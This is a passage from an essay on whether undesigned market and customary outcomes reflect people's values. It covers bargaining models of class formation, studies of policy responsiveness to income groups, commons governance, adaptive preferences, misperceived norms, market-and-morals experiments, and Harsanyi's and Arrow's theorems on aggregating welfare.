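Competition is the best protection against this. If several owners need workers before their crops rot, a worker can go to another farm, and it is the owner who can't wait. This works where there are many owners, they don't act together, and workers can easily leave. If the owners' ancestors took the land by force, there is some merit to the objection that the outcome is coerced rather than voluntary. But that objection is to how the land was acquired, and voluntary dealing from then on will tend to preserve the owners' advantage.

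Early advantages sometimes disappear. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets under democratic government, that Rockefeller began with an enormous lead in oil and Carnegie with one in steel, but Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate their industries worldwide. Resources pass to whoever can make the most of them, and an owner who demands too high a price encourages others to invent substitutes. They add that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his time and political power is more widely spread.

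These are counterexamples to any claim that the first people to gain an advantage keep it for good. But Goldstein and Salib also credit the welfare state and the government's break-up of Standard Oil, both of which were deliberate. Their examples support markets combined with a democracy that corrects them, more than they support leaving undesigned outcomes alone.

### When a meaningless label decides who gets more

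One group can end up with less even if everyone is equally rich, patient and skilled. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a society whose members meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each person demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands add up to 100% or less, both people get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. People remember what their last several opponents demanded and usually make whichever demand would do best against that record, but occasionally they choose at random.

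A person who asks for 30 always gets it. A person who asks for 50 gets it unless the other person asks for 70, and a person who asks for 70 gets it only if the other person asks for 30. Suppose that of the last ten people Ana met, five asked for 70, three asked for 50 and two asked for 30. Based on those ten meetings, asking for 30 would earn her 30, asking for 50 would earn her 25 on average, and asking for 70 would earn her 14 on average. So she asks for 30, which gives the next person she meets a reason to ask for more in future.

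When everyone looks alike, no group can come out ahead. The society either settles on equal halves or gets stuck in a state where some people demand 70% of the pie and others 30%. In that state, many meetings fail and the average share is only about a quarter of the pie.

The researchers then labelled half the people dark and half light. The labels had nothing to do with ability, but people now kept separate memories of each kind of opponent. In one run with 50 people of each kind, the lights came to expect high demands from the darks because of chance events early on. After 225 rounds, darks typically took 70 and lights 30 when they met, although members of each group split equally with one another. In another run, the lights also failed to agree among themselves, and Axtell and colleagues describe the result as a divided underclass under a unified elite.

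Nobody in these runs is prejudiced, and nobody can fix the result alone. A light who asks a dark for 50 gets nothing, because the dark is asking for 70. A dark who asks for only 50 gets it, but the light still asks for 30, so 20 goes to waste.

Other processes that might remove bad rules don't help much either. A 70–30 split is Pareto efficient, because any change that gives lights more gives darks less, so the drift that Miller, Peterson and Duettmann describe would stop there. Hayek's competition between groups would not remove the rule, because a society that divides its pies 70–30 has as much in total as one that divides them equally. *The Evolution of the Market*, a reply to Hayek, adds that a rule can spread without helping any group grow. It can pass from person to person if each follower gains by it, however much it harms others, as a deadly virus can.

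In the model, if random choices are rare, memories long and the population much larger than the length of a memory, society will spend most of its time near equal shares in the very long run. But reaching equal shares can take an extremely long time. Even without labels, ten people who each remember 18 past meetings need about a million rounds on average to get there from the quarrelsome state. Escapes from the class system were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long they take. They note that change could come much faster if people dealt mainly with neighbours, because a few people could then switch first.

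The simulated people also never talk, form a union or object to the pattern. Real people do all three, and a light who notices that every dark demands 70 may organise a boycott. The model shows that a class system could arise without power or malice, but not that any actual one did. Schelling's checkerboard has the same limitation as an account of segregation.

### Why a smaller group can end up with less

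The darks and lights were equally numerous, so chance alone decided which group came out ahead. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, found that unequal numbers can make one group more likely to come out ahead. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population whose members meet at random. About nine in ten of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, while about one in ten of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore get nine times as much practice dealing with the other group and adapt to it faster.

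Fast learning can be a disadvantage. Suppose people demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10, and all three demands are equally common at first because nobody knows what to expect. On average, asking for 4 earns 4, asking for 5 earns 3.3 and asking for 6 earns 2, so the minority soon learns to ask for 4. Majority members learn more slowly because they meet minority members less often. By the time they adjust, the minority is asking for 4, and the majority's best response is to ask for 6.

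In Bruner's simulations, two groups of the same size settled on an equal split in nearly 60% of runs, and each group was equally likely to get the larger share in the rest. When the minority made up 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of runs and the larger share in under 7%. Bruner calls this a cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species sometimes benefits more.

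O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found that the effect was stronger when people learned from a limited memory, as in the class model. With a low demand of 4.5 and a large enough majority, the majority almost always got the larger share. But the effect reversed when the low demand was very small. The table gives the average earnings from each demand at the start, when all three are equally common.

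| Demands out of 10 | Low earns | Middle earns | High earns | Group that O'Connor found gains from the difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Majority |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority, slightly |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 3.3 | 3 | Minority, slightly |

Learning quickly hurts the minority when a low demand does better than a high one at the start, and can help it when the high demand does better. In the lower two rows, most runs end in an equal split, so the minority's advantage is small. O'Connor also found a slight advantage for the minority when people could choose among nine demands, from 10% to 90%.

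Several realistic changes to the game turn the result back against the minority. If people prefer a small, certain amount to a larger, risky one, low demands become more attractive, and the majority gains even in versions of the game where it otherwise wouldn't. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets tend to be more averse to risk, so a poor minority would be more disadvantaged than a rich one. Mild suspicion of strangers also helps the majority. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a 90% majority, the majority took the larger share in about 20% of runs without this suspicion, and in about 85% when people always opened with a high demand to strangers. Existing discrimination has a similar result, because minority members quickly adapt to it.

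The effect also depends on how people learn. Bruner found that it disappears if the same fraction of each group revises its behaviour in every round, since neither group then learns faster. It can reverse in other kinds of bargaining. When a 5% minority that preferred a coffeehouse had to choose a meeting place with a majority that preferred a teahouse, the minority got its preference in over 64% of runs.

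In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin looked for the effect among people playing a game for money. Each of the 14 sessions had a majority group of six people and a minority group of two, though nobody told the players there were groups. In every round, each minority member played someone from the majority. Both players chose 4 or 6, and if both chose 6, neither earned anything. Each minority member played all 100 rounds, while each majority member played about 33.

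Both groups chose 4 about equally often in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20, the minority chose it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the researchers call it suggestive because they ran so few sessions. They had removed the option of an equal split, which many people would have taken. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people can fall into this pattern, but it is not evidence that the pattern explains any real minority's disadvantage.

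Being few is a handicap for the minority in these models, although it was part of why Olson's ten producers won. The producers can act together, and each has a great deal at stake. Members of the minority act alone and cannot agree to hold out for half. O'Connor compares the majority's advantage to that of a driver in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window will usually win, because only the other driver can still change course. The landowner with a full barn has a similar advantage over the worker.

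Groups can differ in how fast they adapt for reasons other than size. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) applies the idea to researchers deciding whose name goes first on a paper, where the difference in speed comes from how much each side has at stake in collaborating. The paper argues that this probably doesn't explain why some fields list authors alphabetically, since people named Smith don't have more at stake than people named Anderson, and that convenience or historical accident is a more likely explanation.

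### Whose preferences US policy follows

The most famous test of whether narrow interests prevail in practice is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. It then estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Affluent people and business groups appeared to have substantial influence, while average citizens appeared to have "little or no independent influence".

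Average citizens may still often get what they want. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that rich and middle-income people agree on more than 90% of proposals, and that the rich win only a little more often when they disagree, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from Gilens's data. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens replied that average citizens may win only because the affluent happen to want the same thing. Policy would then match average citizens' preferences without responding to them.

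It is hard to separate the influence of middle-income people from that of the affluent statistically. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the test tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) makes a broader criticism. Support among middle-income and affluent people has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Because of this overlap, Gilens had earlier looked only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this selection can itself make policy appear to ignore the poor.

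The table adapts an example from a reader of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, who used a few invented proposals to illustrate part of the problem. The government gives the poor and the rich equal weight, but for some other reason, proposals the rich like more have a 10-point advantage and those the poor like more have a 10-point disadvantage.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
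|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four proposals, adoption tends to rise with support among the poor. But an analyst who looks only at proposals 2 and 3, where the groups disagree, will see adoption fall as support among the poor rises and conclude that the government does the opposite of what the poor want.

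Enns ran simulations that gave the poorest and the affluent equal influence and otherwise matched Gilens's data. Gilens's method estimated an influence of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as his real results of 0.02 and 0.46. When Enns corrected for this bias in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. But a corrected method also estimated about equal influence for both groups in a simulation where only the affluent had any. The data therefore can't show whether the government ignores the poor or listens to them. Enns finds that the method Gilens and Page used in 2014 is also inconclusive, because its results depend heavily on a guess about measurement error.

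Even after the correction, proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than the poor do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to what Gilens had claimed all along. Enns replied that the pattern may not benefit the affluent at all. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poorest favoured cutting Medicare by $700 million. Under this pattern, that gap made the cut more likely to pass, even though most affluent people opposed it.

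If Enns is right, the beneficiaries may be a much smaller group. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, an amount two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The surveys contain almost no data on billionaires, and Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably rises steeply towards the very top. The surveys also cover only proposals that were already on the agenda.

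Enns's remaining analysis compares the public as a whole with interest groups. Public opinion and business groups both predict policy, with estimates of 3.11 and 2.37, and the difference is not statistically significant. The estimate for mass-membership groups is 1.11. Enns cautions that this may not be the right model either. If it is, the public has considerable influence, but a few dozen organisations at most have influence comparable to everyone else's, which is roughly what Olson would lead one to expect.

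Studies across many countries mostly find that politics modestly favours the rich. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2023) covers about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years and finds that governments are more likely to adopt policies that the rich support. Schakel and Burgoon (2021), in *The party road to representation*, compared public opinion with party platforms in 39 democracies and found that platforms matched the wishes of richer voters more closely than those of poorer ones. The gap was smaller among left-wing parties but still present. Some of the bias may therefore arise before lobbyists approach anyone in office, perhaps because richer people vote more and parties court them.

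The University of Geneva researchers Käppner, Joosten and colleagues combined surveys from more than 50 countries and examined redistribution in the richer ones. They found some evidence that policy responds less to the poor than to others, but no evidence that it systematically favours the affluent over people on middle incomes. Enns's criticism also applies to several studies outside the United States that kept only proposals on which income groups disagreed. The international evidence that the poor get less of what they want is fairly good, but the evidence that a small elite gets its way against everyone else is much weaker.

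### Captured planners and well-run commons

If an official is asked to correct these outcomes, the ten producers have just as much reason to lobby that official. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Officials also have their own interests, and Stewart lists politicians and bureaucrats alongside corporations among those who advance themselves in ways that don't benefit society.

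A fair comparison is therefore between real markets and customs and the officials who would really be in charge. Suppose an agency that costs $2 million a year could review the import rule. An honest agency would abolish it, for a gain of $10 million. An agency under the producers' control would make it twice as strict, for a further loss of $10 million. If *p* is the chance of capture, the expected gain in millions is

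10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 2 = 8 − 20*p*,

so the agency is worth having only if the chance of capture is below 40%. Nobody can know *p* exactly, but the history of similar agencies gives some idea of it.

This reply is strong against anyone who compares a flawed market with a perfect planner. It doesn't show that the market's outcome reflects people's values, because a process can be better than a captured agency and still serve ten producers at the expense of ten million consumers. Officials can also do better than the market. Tobacco companies had a strong incentive to capture health policy, yet governments taxed cigarettes and restricted smoking.

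People can sometimes govern a shared resource themselves, instead of leaving the outcome alone or handing it to a distant official. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that each of them is tempted to overuse. Olson's argument suggests that they will ruin it unless somebody forces them not to. Goldstein and Salib prefer private property for such resources, but they cite Ostrom in acknowledging that self-government is sometimes possible.

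In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. In the 1970s their cooperative began to work out a system for sharing them. Every September the fishers listed the usable sites, spaced them so that nets didn't block each other, and drew lots for where each boat would start. Each day from September to January, every boat moved one site to the east, and for the rest of the season it moved one site to the west. Everyone got a turn at the good sites, and a fisher who arrived at a good one on his day would quickly notice if someone else had taken it.

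Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them, and users watched each other or hired someone to do so. Penalties started small, and disputes took little time or money to settle. These features counter several of the mechanisms that favour narrow interests. For example, a fisher who reports a cheat protects his own turn at a good site, so he gets much of the benefit of enforcing the rule. Drawing lots stops a fisher who can wait longer, or who belongs to the larger group, from holding out for the best places.

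These cases count against the view that only private property or the state can prevent ruin. They give weaker support to undesigned order, because the fishers discussed, tested and deliberately changed their rules. Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, elsewhere in Turkey, where local fishers, larger boats and charter operators competed without any working agreement. The successes mostly involved people who knew each other and expected to stay, and ten million consumers can't watch one another as a hundred fishers can.

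The rules a group develops do not necessarily serve people outside it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The rule helped protect the pasture for centuries, but the village also barred outsiders who bought land there from using the pasture.

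## Values that the process itself has shaped

The harvest worker accepted 29% of the crop because he couldn't afford to wait. His grandchildren may grow up in a district where every worker gets about that share, and come to think it fair. A survey would then find that they have what they want and approve of it, even when they are informed and free to speak. The outcome would now pass the tests of match and endorsement, although workers get no more of the crop than before.

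People learn what to want partly from the markets, families and customs around them. So when outcomes match people's values, the values may have adjusted to the outcomes rather than the other way round. Suppose an office thermostat is set to 17 degrees and the staff prefer 21. Someone might turn it up to 21, or it might be jammed and the staff might slowly come to prefer 17. A later survey would find that the temperature matched their preference in either case, but only in the first would they have got what they originally wanted. A process can also respond to wants that it created, as when a drinks company persuades people to want a new flavour and then sells it to them.

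Someone whose parents taught her to hate cruelty is right to hate it, even though her upbringing caused the value. But when people approve of a custom because they are used to it, their approval is weaker evidence that the custom is good. Suppose an observer thinks an old custom is equally likely to be good or bad for the people who follow it. If people approve of 90% of good customs and, because they are used to them, 85% of bad ones, their approval should raise the observer's confidence that the custom is good only from 50% to 51%. If they approved of only 30% of bad customs, it should rise to 75%.

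*F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (Perote-Peña, 2025) quotes Hayek's view that man "became intelligent by submitting to new rules of conduct", and not the other way round. If customs formed people's minds, people's values are not an independent check on those customs. Perote-Peña, who is sympathetic to Hayek, warns that this way of thinking gives inherited traditions a legitimacy that people could use to justify conservatism.

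### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used this story as his model of adaptive preferences. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if a lack of options may have shaped those wants.

Suppose a fox values the grapes on a trellis at 10 and the berries on the ground at 4, and a farmer could lower the trellis at a cost of 3. Lowering it is worthwhile because the fox would gain 6. But if the fox decides that the grapes are worth only 2 because it can't reach them, it would keep eating berries even if the farmer lowered the trellis, and the 3 would be wasted.

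Elster didn't think every change of taste is like this. A villager who moves to the city and finds she prefers it has learned something from trying both, and she would probably still prefer the city if she had to move back. A Stoic who trains himself not to want what he can't have has chosen the change. But the fox changed its mind without noticing, and would probably change it back if it could reach the grapes. Some people react the opposite way and want a thing more because it is out of reach.

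The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to severe deprivation. He argued that people with little hope of improvement often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. One of his examples is a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, since women there generally fared worse. He thought the widows had stopped regarding their ailments as worth mentioning.

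The widows may instead have known that they were ill and seen no point in telling an official. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned against assuming that people in such positions have lost sight of their own interests. She discussed women in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion, disliked its limits and also valued the standing it gave them. They knew they were making the best of the few choices they had.

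Better evidence of adaptation comes from changing what people can expect and seeing whether their wants change. A 1993 law in India reserved the leadership of some village councils, chosen at random, for women. The economist Lori Beaman and colleagues reported in 2012 that after two terms under a woman leader, the gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and for their daughters was 20% smaller than in villages that never had a reserved seat. The gap between adolescent boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller. So part of the difference had been an adjustment to what girls could expect, though most of it remained.

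### Obeying a rule that most people privately reject

The fox in the fable sincerely stops wanting the grapes, but other people go on wanting something and hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Each person who hides a want gives others who share it another reason to think they are alone.

Suppose ten villagers all dislike a dress rule. One will speak out whatever the others do. Two will speak only after two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others, respectively. The first villager speaks and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the villagers who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. She speaks, which is enough for the next villager, and so on until all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of the rule has changed. Kuran used this kind of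 reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether a norm in Saudi Arabia rested on men misjudging one another's opinions. Husbands there commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. In the researchers' 2018 national survey of young married men, only 4% had a wife working outside the home. The main experiment brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, although the average man knew half the people in the room.

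The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The researchers phoned three to five months later to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and doing the same job outside the home for more money. The company told a random subset of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

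| What happened | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The rise in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The researchers could not detect a change in how many wives were employed. They also checked whether men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some men in the national survey said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their view of any single one. This method put support at 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

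This is strong evidence that a norm can last without the private support people assume it has, but weaker evidence about what Saudi men would choose for their own families. Even among the men who learned the truth, two-thirds preferred the gift card. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still want his wife at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's work, but finds markedly different patterns in answers about how that work affects the family.

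Hidden disagreement and adaptation lead to opposite errors. When people hide what they think, the outcome fits their values less well than it appears to, and an anonymous survey can reveal the gap. The survey finds no gap if people's values have adapted to the outcome, because they mean what they say.

### Do markets change people's morals?

Markets may shape the values that people use to judge them. Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave people in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality, apparently because they came to know markets better and distrust them less. These investors may have learned something true about markets, or just got used to them.

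In a more famous experiment on harm to a third party, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters really killed or kept them according to the choices. Of those deciding alone, 46% took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that market, 72% of sellers would accept €10 or less. The market made little difference for goods with no moral significance. In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk describes an excuse available in markets with many traders: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

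The comparison was flawed because people deciding alone chose once, while the traders bargained in ten rounds and Falk and Szech counted each seller's lowest price. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but only by cancelling a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the proportion of people who were willing to cancel it for 10 francs or less.

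| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But with the number of rounds held equal, the market makes no significant difference. Counting the lowest of ten prices exaggerates the effect of repetition, because someone with a one-in-five chance of giving in each round has an 89% chance of giving in at least once. Even by each person's median price, though, the figure rose to 57% in both ten-round versions, so this exaggeration doesn't explain the whole increase. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may feel a generous choice in one round entitles them to a selfish one in another. They don't claim that markets never erode morals.

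*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, examines the excuse that someone else will make the trade if you don't. In the earlier experiments, a trader who refused usually prevented some harm, because nobody could trade more than one unit. Ziegler and colleagues had people make trades that reduced donations for measles vaccines, and repeated the individual choices as often as the markets. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 83% when any trader could supply the whole market, so that one person's refusal prevented nothing. Traders were also more active when the researchers led them to expect that others would be.

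Participants rated such trading about equally inappropriate in all of these markets, and only slightly less inappropriate than in individual decisions. So the market had led them to act against standards that it had mostly left unchanged, which is a failure of endorsement rather than a case of adaptation.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a typical person under competition would rank at about the 47th percentile of people without it. The true effect varied a lot between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If those effects also follow a bell curve, competition would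 improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten, so it would be a mistake to rely on any one design. Competition caused no clear harm in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly.

### Honest with strangers, careless of bystanders

Comparisons between societies suggest that markets have a good influence. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports on games played by 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. In one game, a player divides a day's wage with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The average gift ranged from 26% to 47% of the money across populations, and was higher where people bought more of their food instead of growing or catching it. Allowing for other differences, a community that bought all its food would give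 about 17 percentage points more than one that bought none.

The pattern has exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who buy almost no food but made fairly high offers. It is also only a correlation, and people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to build markets. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024) provides stronger evidence of causation. In the Arsi homeland in Ethiopia, markets grew out of military camps that Emperor Menelik had placed for defence, not trade. Rustagi compared people of the same clan who attend the same market but live at different distances from it. Those who lived about an hour's walk further away were less willing to match another player's contributions to a shared fund, and spent six fewer hours a month guarding their community's forest.

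The effect appeared only where people mainly traded livestock, whose quality is hard to check, and not where they traded goods that buyers could easily inspect. A buyer who can't tell a sick cow from a healthy one needs a seller she can trust. Evidence from Greenland also suggests that trade leads people to treat a wider range of others decently. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) found that in 13 villages there, people who took part in the market economy discriminated less against outsiders than neighbours who lived by hunting and fishing.

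These findings are compatible because they concern how people treat different groups, and over different lengths of time. Henrich's and Rustagi's games test how people treat someone they are dealing with, after a lifetime near or far from markets. The mouse and vaccine experiments test how people who all grew up in market societies treat an absent victim, over about an hour. A herder may be honest about his cow's health and still sell it to a tannery that poisons a river, reasoning that the tannery would otherwise buy another cow. Trade gives him a reason to earn the buyer's trust, but no reason to consider the people downstream.

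If the long-run findings are right, markets form some of the values people use to judge markets. Most readers will think fairness to strangers is an improvement, but most also grew up buying their food from strangers, which may have shaped that judgment. A Hadza forager might put more weight on sharing with kin.

### Ways out of the circle

Asking what people would approve of if they were informed works well against hidden disagreement, as the Saudi experiment shows. It works less well against adaptation, because people weigh new information using the values they already have. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a stricter condition, that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. If the landowners ran the village school and taught that three parts in ten was fair, the grandchildren's agreement is no evidence that it was.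 This condition is useful where someone has the power to teach a lesson that serves their interests, but it is harder to apply to a custom that nobody controls, since upbringing partly shapes everyone's judgement.

Another check is whether people are free to leave. Elster held that people who are free to do otherwise can't want something merely because they have no choice. More than four in five young Amish, for example, choose to join the church knowing that another way of life exists. But their formal schooling ends at about fourteen, and leaving could mean living apart from nearly everyone they love. People can also be free to leave individually and still be caught in a collective trap, as the students on TikTok show. The best witnesses are people who have lived for years under both arrangements and could go back to either, though people who move are rarely typical of those who stay.

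An outcome has stronger support when people raised under different institutions approve of it. Followers of the custom discussed earlier would approve of it 90% of the time if it were good and 85% if it were bad, so their approval alone should raise an observer's confidence that it is good only from 50% to 51%. Outsiders, who haven't got used to the custom, might approve 60% of the time if it were good and 30% if it were bad. If both groups approve, and their judgements are otherwise independent, the observer's confidence should rise from 50% to 68%.

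Independent judgements are hard to find. People in very different societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history, and few of those societies gave the enslaved a say. If Hanson is right that national cultures are merging into one, there will be fewer independent societies to compare. Agreement on goods such as health, which serve almost any aim, leaves many of the harder choices unsettled. Still, a judgement that people hold after getting better information, having a real chance to leave and comparing their society with others is much better evidence of their values than contentment with the only life they have known.

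### A utility function needs the same input

The same problem can arise when a planner replaces undesigned outcomes by writing down what people value and maximising that. The numbers in a utility function have to come from people's choices, answers or judgements, all of which adaptation can affect. For example, a planner who relied on the Singur survey would send the doctors to the widowers, and one who inferred the fox's utility from what it eats would leave the trellis where it is.

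Maximising also tempts us to change the wants instead of the world. Suppose lowering the trellis takes 3 units of effort, while persuading the fox that grapes are sour takes 1. By the fox's original values, lowering the trellis yields a net gain of 3 and persuasion a net loss of 1. But if the goal is for the fox to end up with its favourite food, persuasion achieves that with 2 fewer units of effort. Someone has to decide which of the fox's preferences count, and a utility function built from one set of them can't settle that. This problem is even harder to avoid if conventions cause personal values, as the AI researcher Joel Leibo and his co-authors believe.

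Sen's answer was to judge a society by what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat well, read and move about freely, and not only by how satisfied they are. A medical examination can detect a widow's anaemia whatever she says about her health, so the judgement depends less on adapted wants. But someone still has to choose which abilities to include and how much each one counts, and institutions and culture have shaped that person's values too.

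Writing values down protects them from later manipulation, because a company's advertising can't change a finished document. But it also preserves any adaptation that has already taken place. A utility function drawn from the opinions of Chinese parents in 1850 would probably have counted bound feet as a benefit to their daughters, and would have gone on doing so after the parents changed their minds.

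## Market outcomes compared with a social utility function

Suppose a planner has solved the problem of adaptation and has a utility function for each person that records what that person values on reflection. The planner still needs a social welfare function, which is a rule that combines these individual utilities into a single ranking of outcomes. Anyone who judges a market by how well its results serve people relies on some rule of this kind, and different rules lead to very different judgments of the same market.

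### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a reasonable planner has to add people's utilities together. His argument concerns lotteries, meaning choices that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person follows the expected-utility rule, which weights outcomes by their probabilities.
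2. The planner's overall ranking follows the same rule.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that any overall ranking that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

An example shows why the conditions are so restrictive. One outcome gives Maya a utility of 10 and Leo 0, a second gives Maya 0 and Leo 10, and a third gives each of them 4. A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 5, so it is better for both than the third outcome, and by condition 3 it is better overall. By condition 2, the overall value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results. At least one of the unequal outcomes must therefore rank above the equal one, even if the planner strongly dislikes inequality.

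Someone who cares about equality can reject condition 3, because the toss is certain to leave either Maya or Leo with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that condition 2 leaves no room for fairness. If giving the only concert ticket to Maya would be as good as giving it to Leo, the condition implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Maya. Even unanimity can be misleading when people disagree about the probabilities. Two men may both want a duel because each is sure he will win, but at least one of them is overconfident.

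Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles and may not measure how well people's lives go. If a woman takes £40 for certain over an even chance of £100, that may be because she dislikes risk, rather than because the extra money would do her little good. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning until decision theory offered one, so there is no independent quantity for Harsanyi's utilities to misrepresent, which would make this part of the dispute a disagreement about what the word means.

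Greaves does accept another criticism, which matters more for judging markets. A person's utility scale has no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the planner multiplies all Maya's numbers by 100, they still describe the same preferences, but she now counts a hundred times as much in a plain sum. So the theorem requires the planner to use a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights.

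Harsanyi tried to justify equal weights with a second argument, in which an observer chooses between societies while having an equal chance of being any person in the chosen one. The philosopher John Rawls replied that someone in that position would choose the society whose worst-off member does best. The observer also has to compare being Maya with being Leo, and many economists doubt that anyone can do that.

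### What rankings alone cannot deliver

A planner who shares that doubt might try to use only the order in which each person ranks the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this doesn't work. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all of the following conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
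- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

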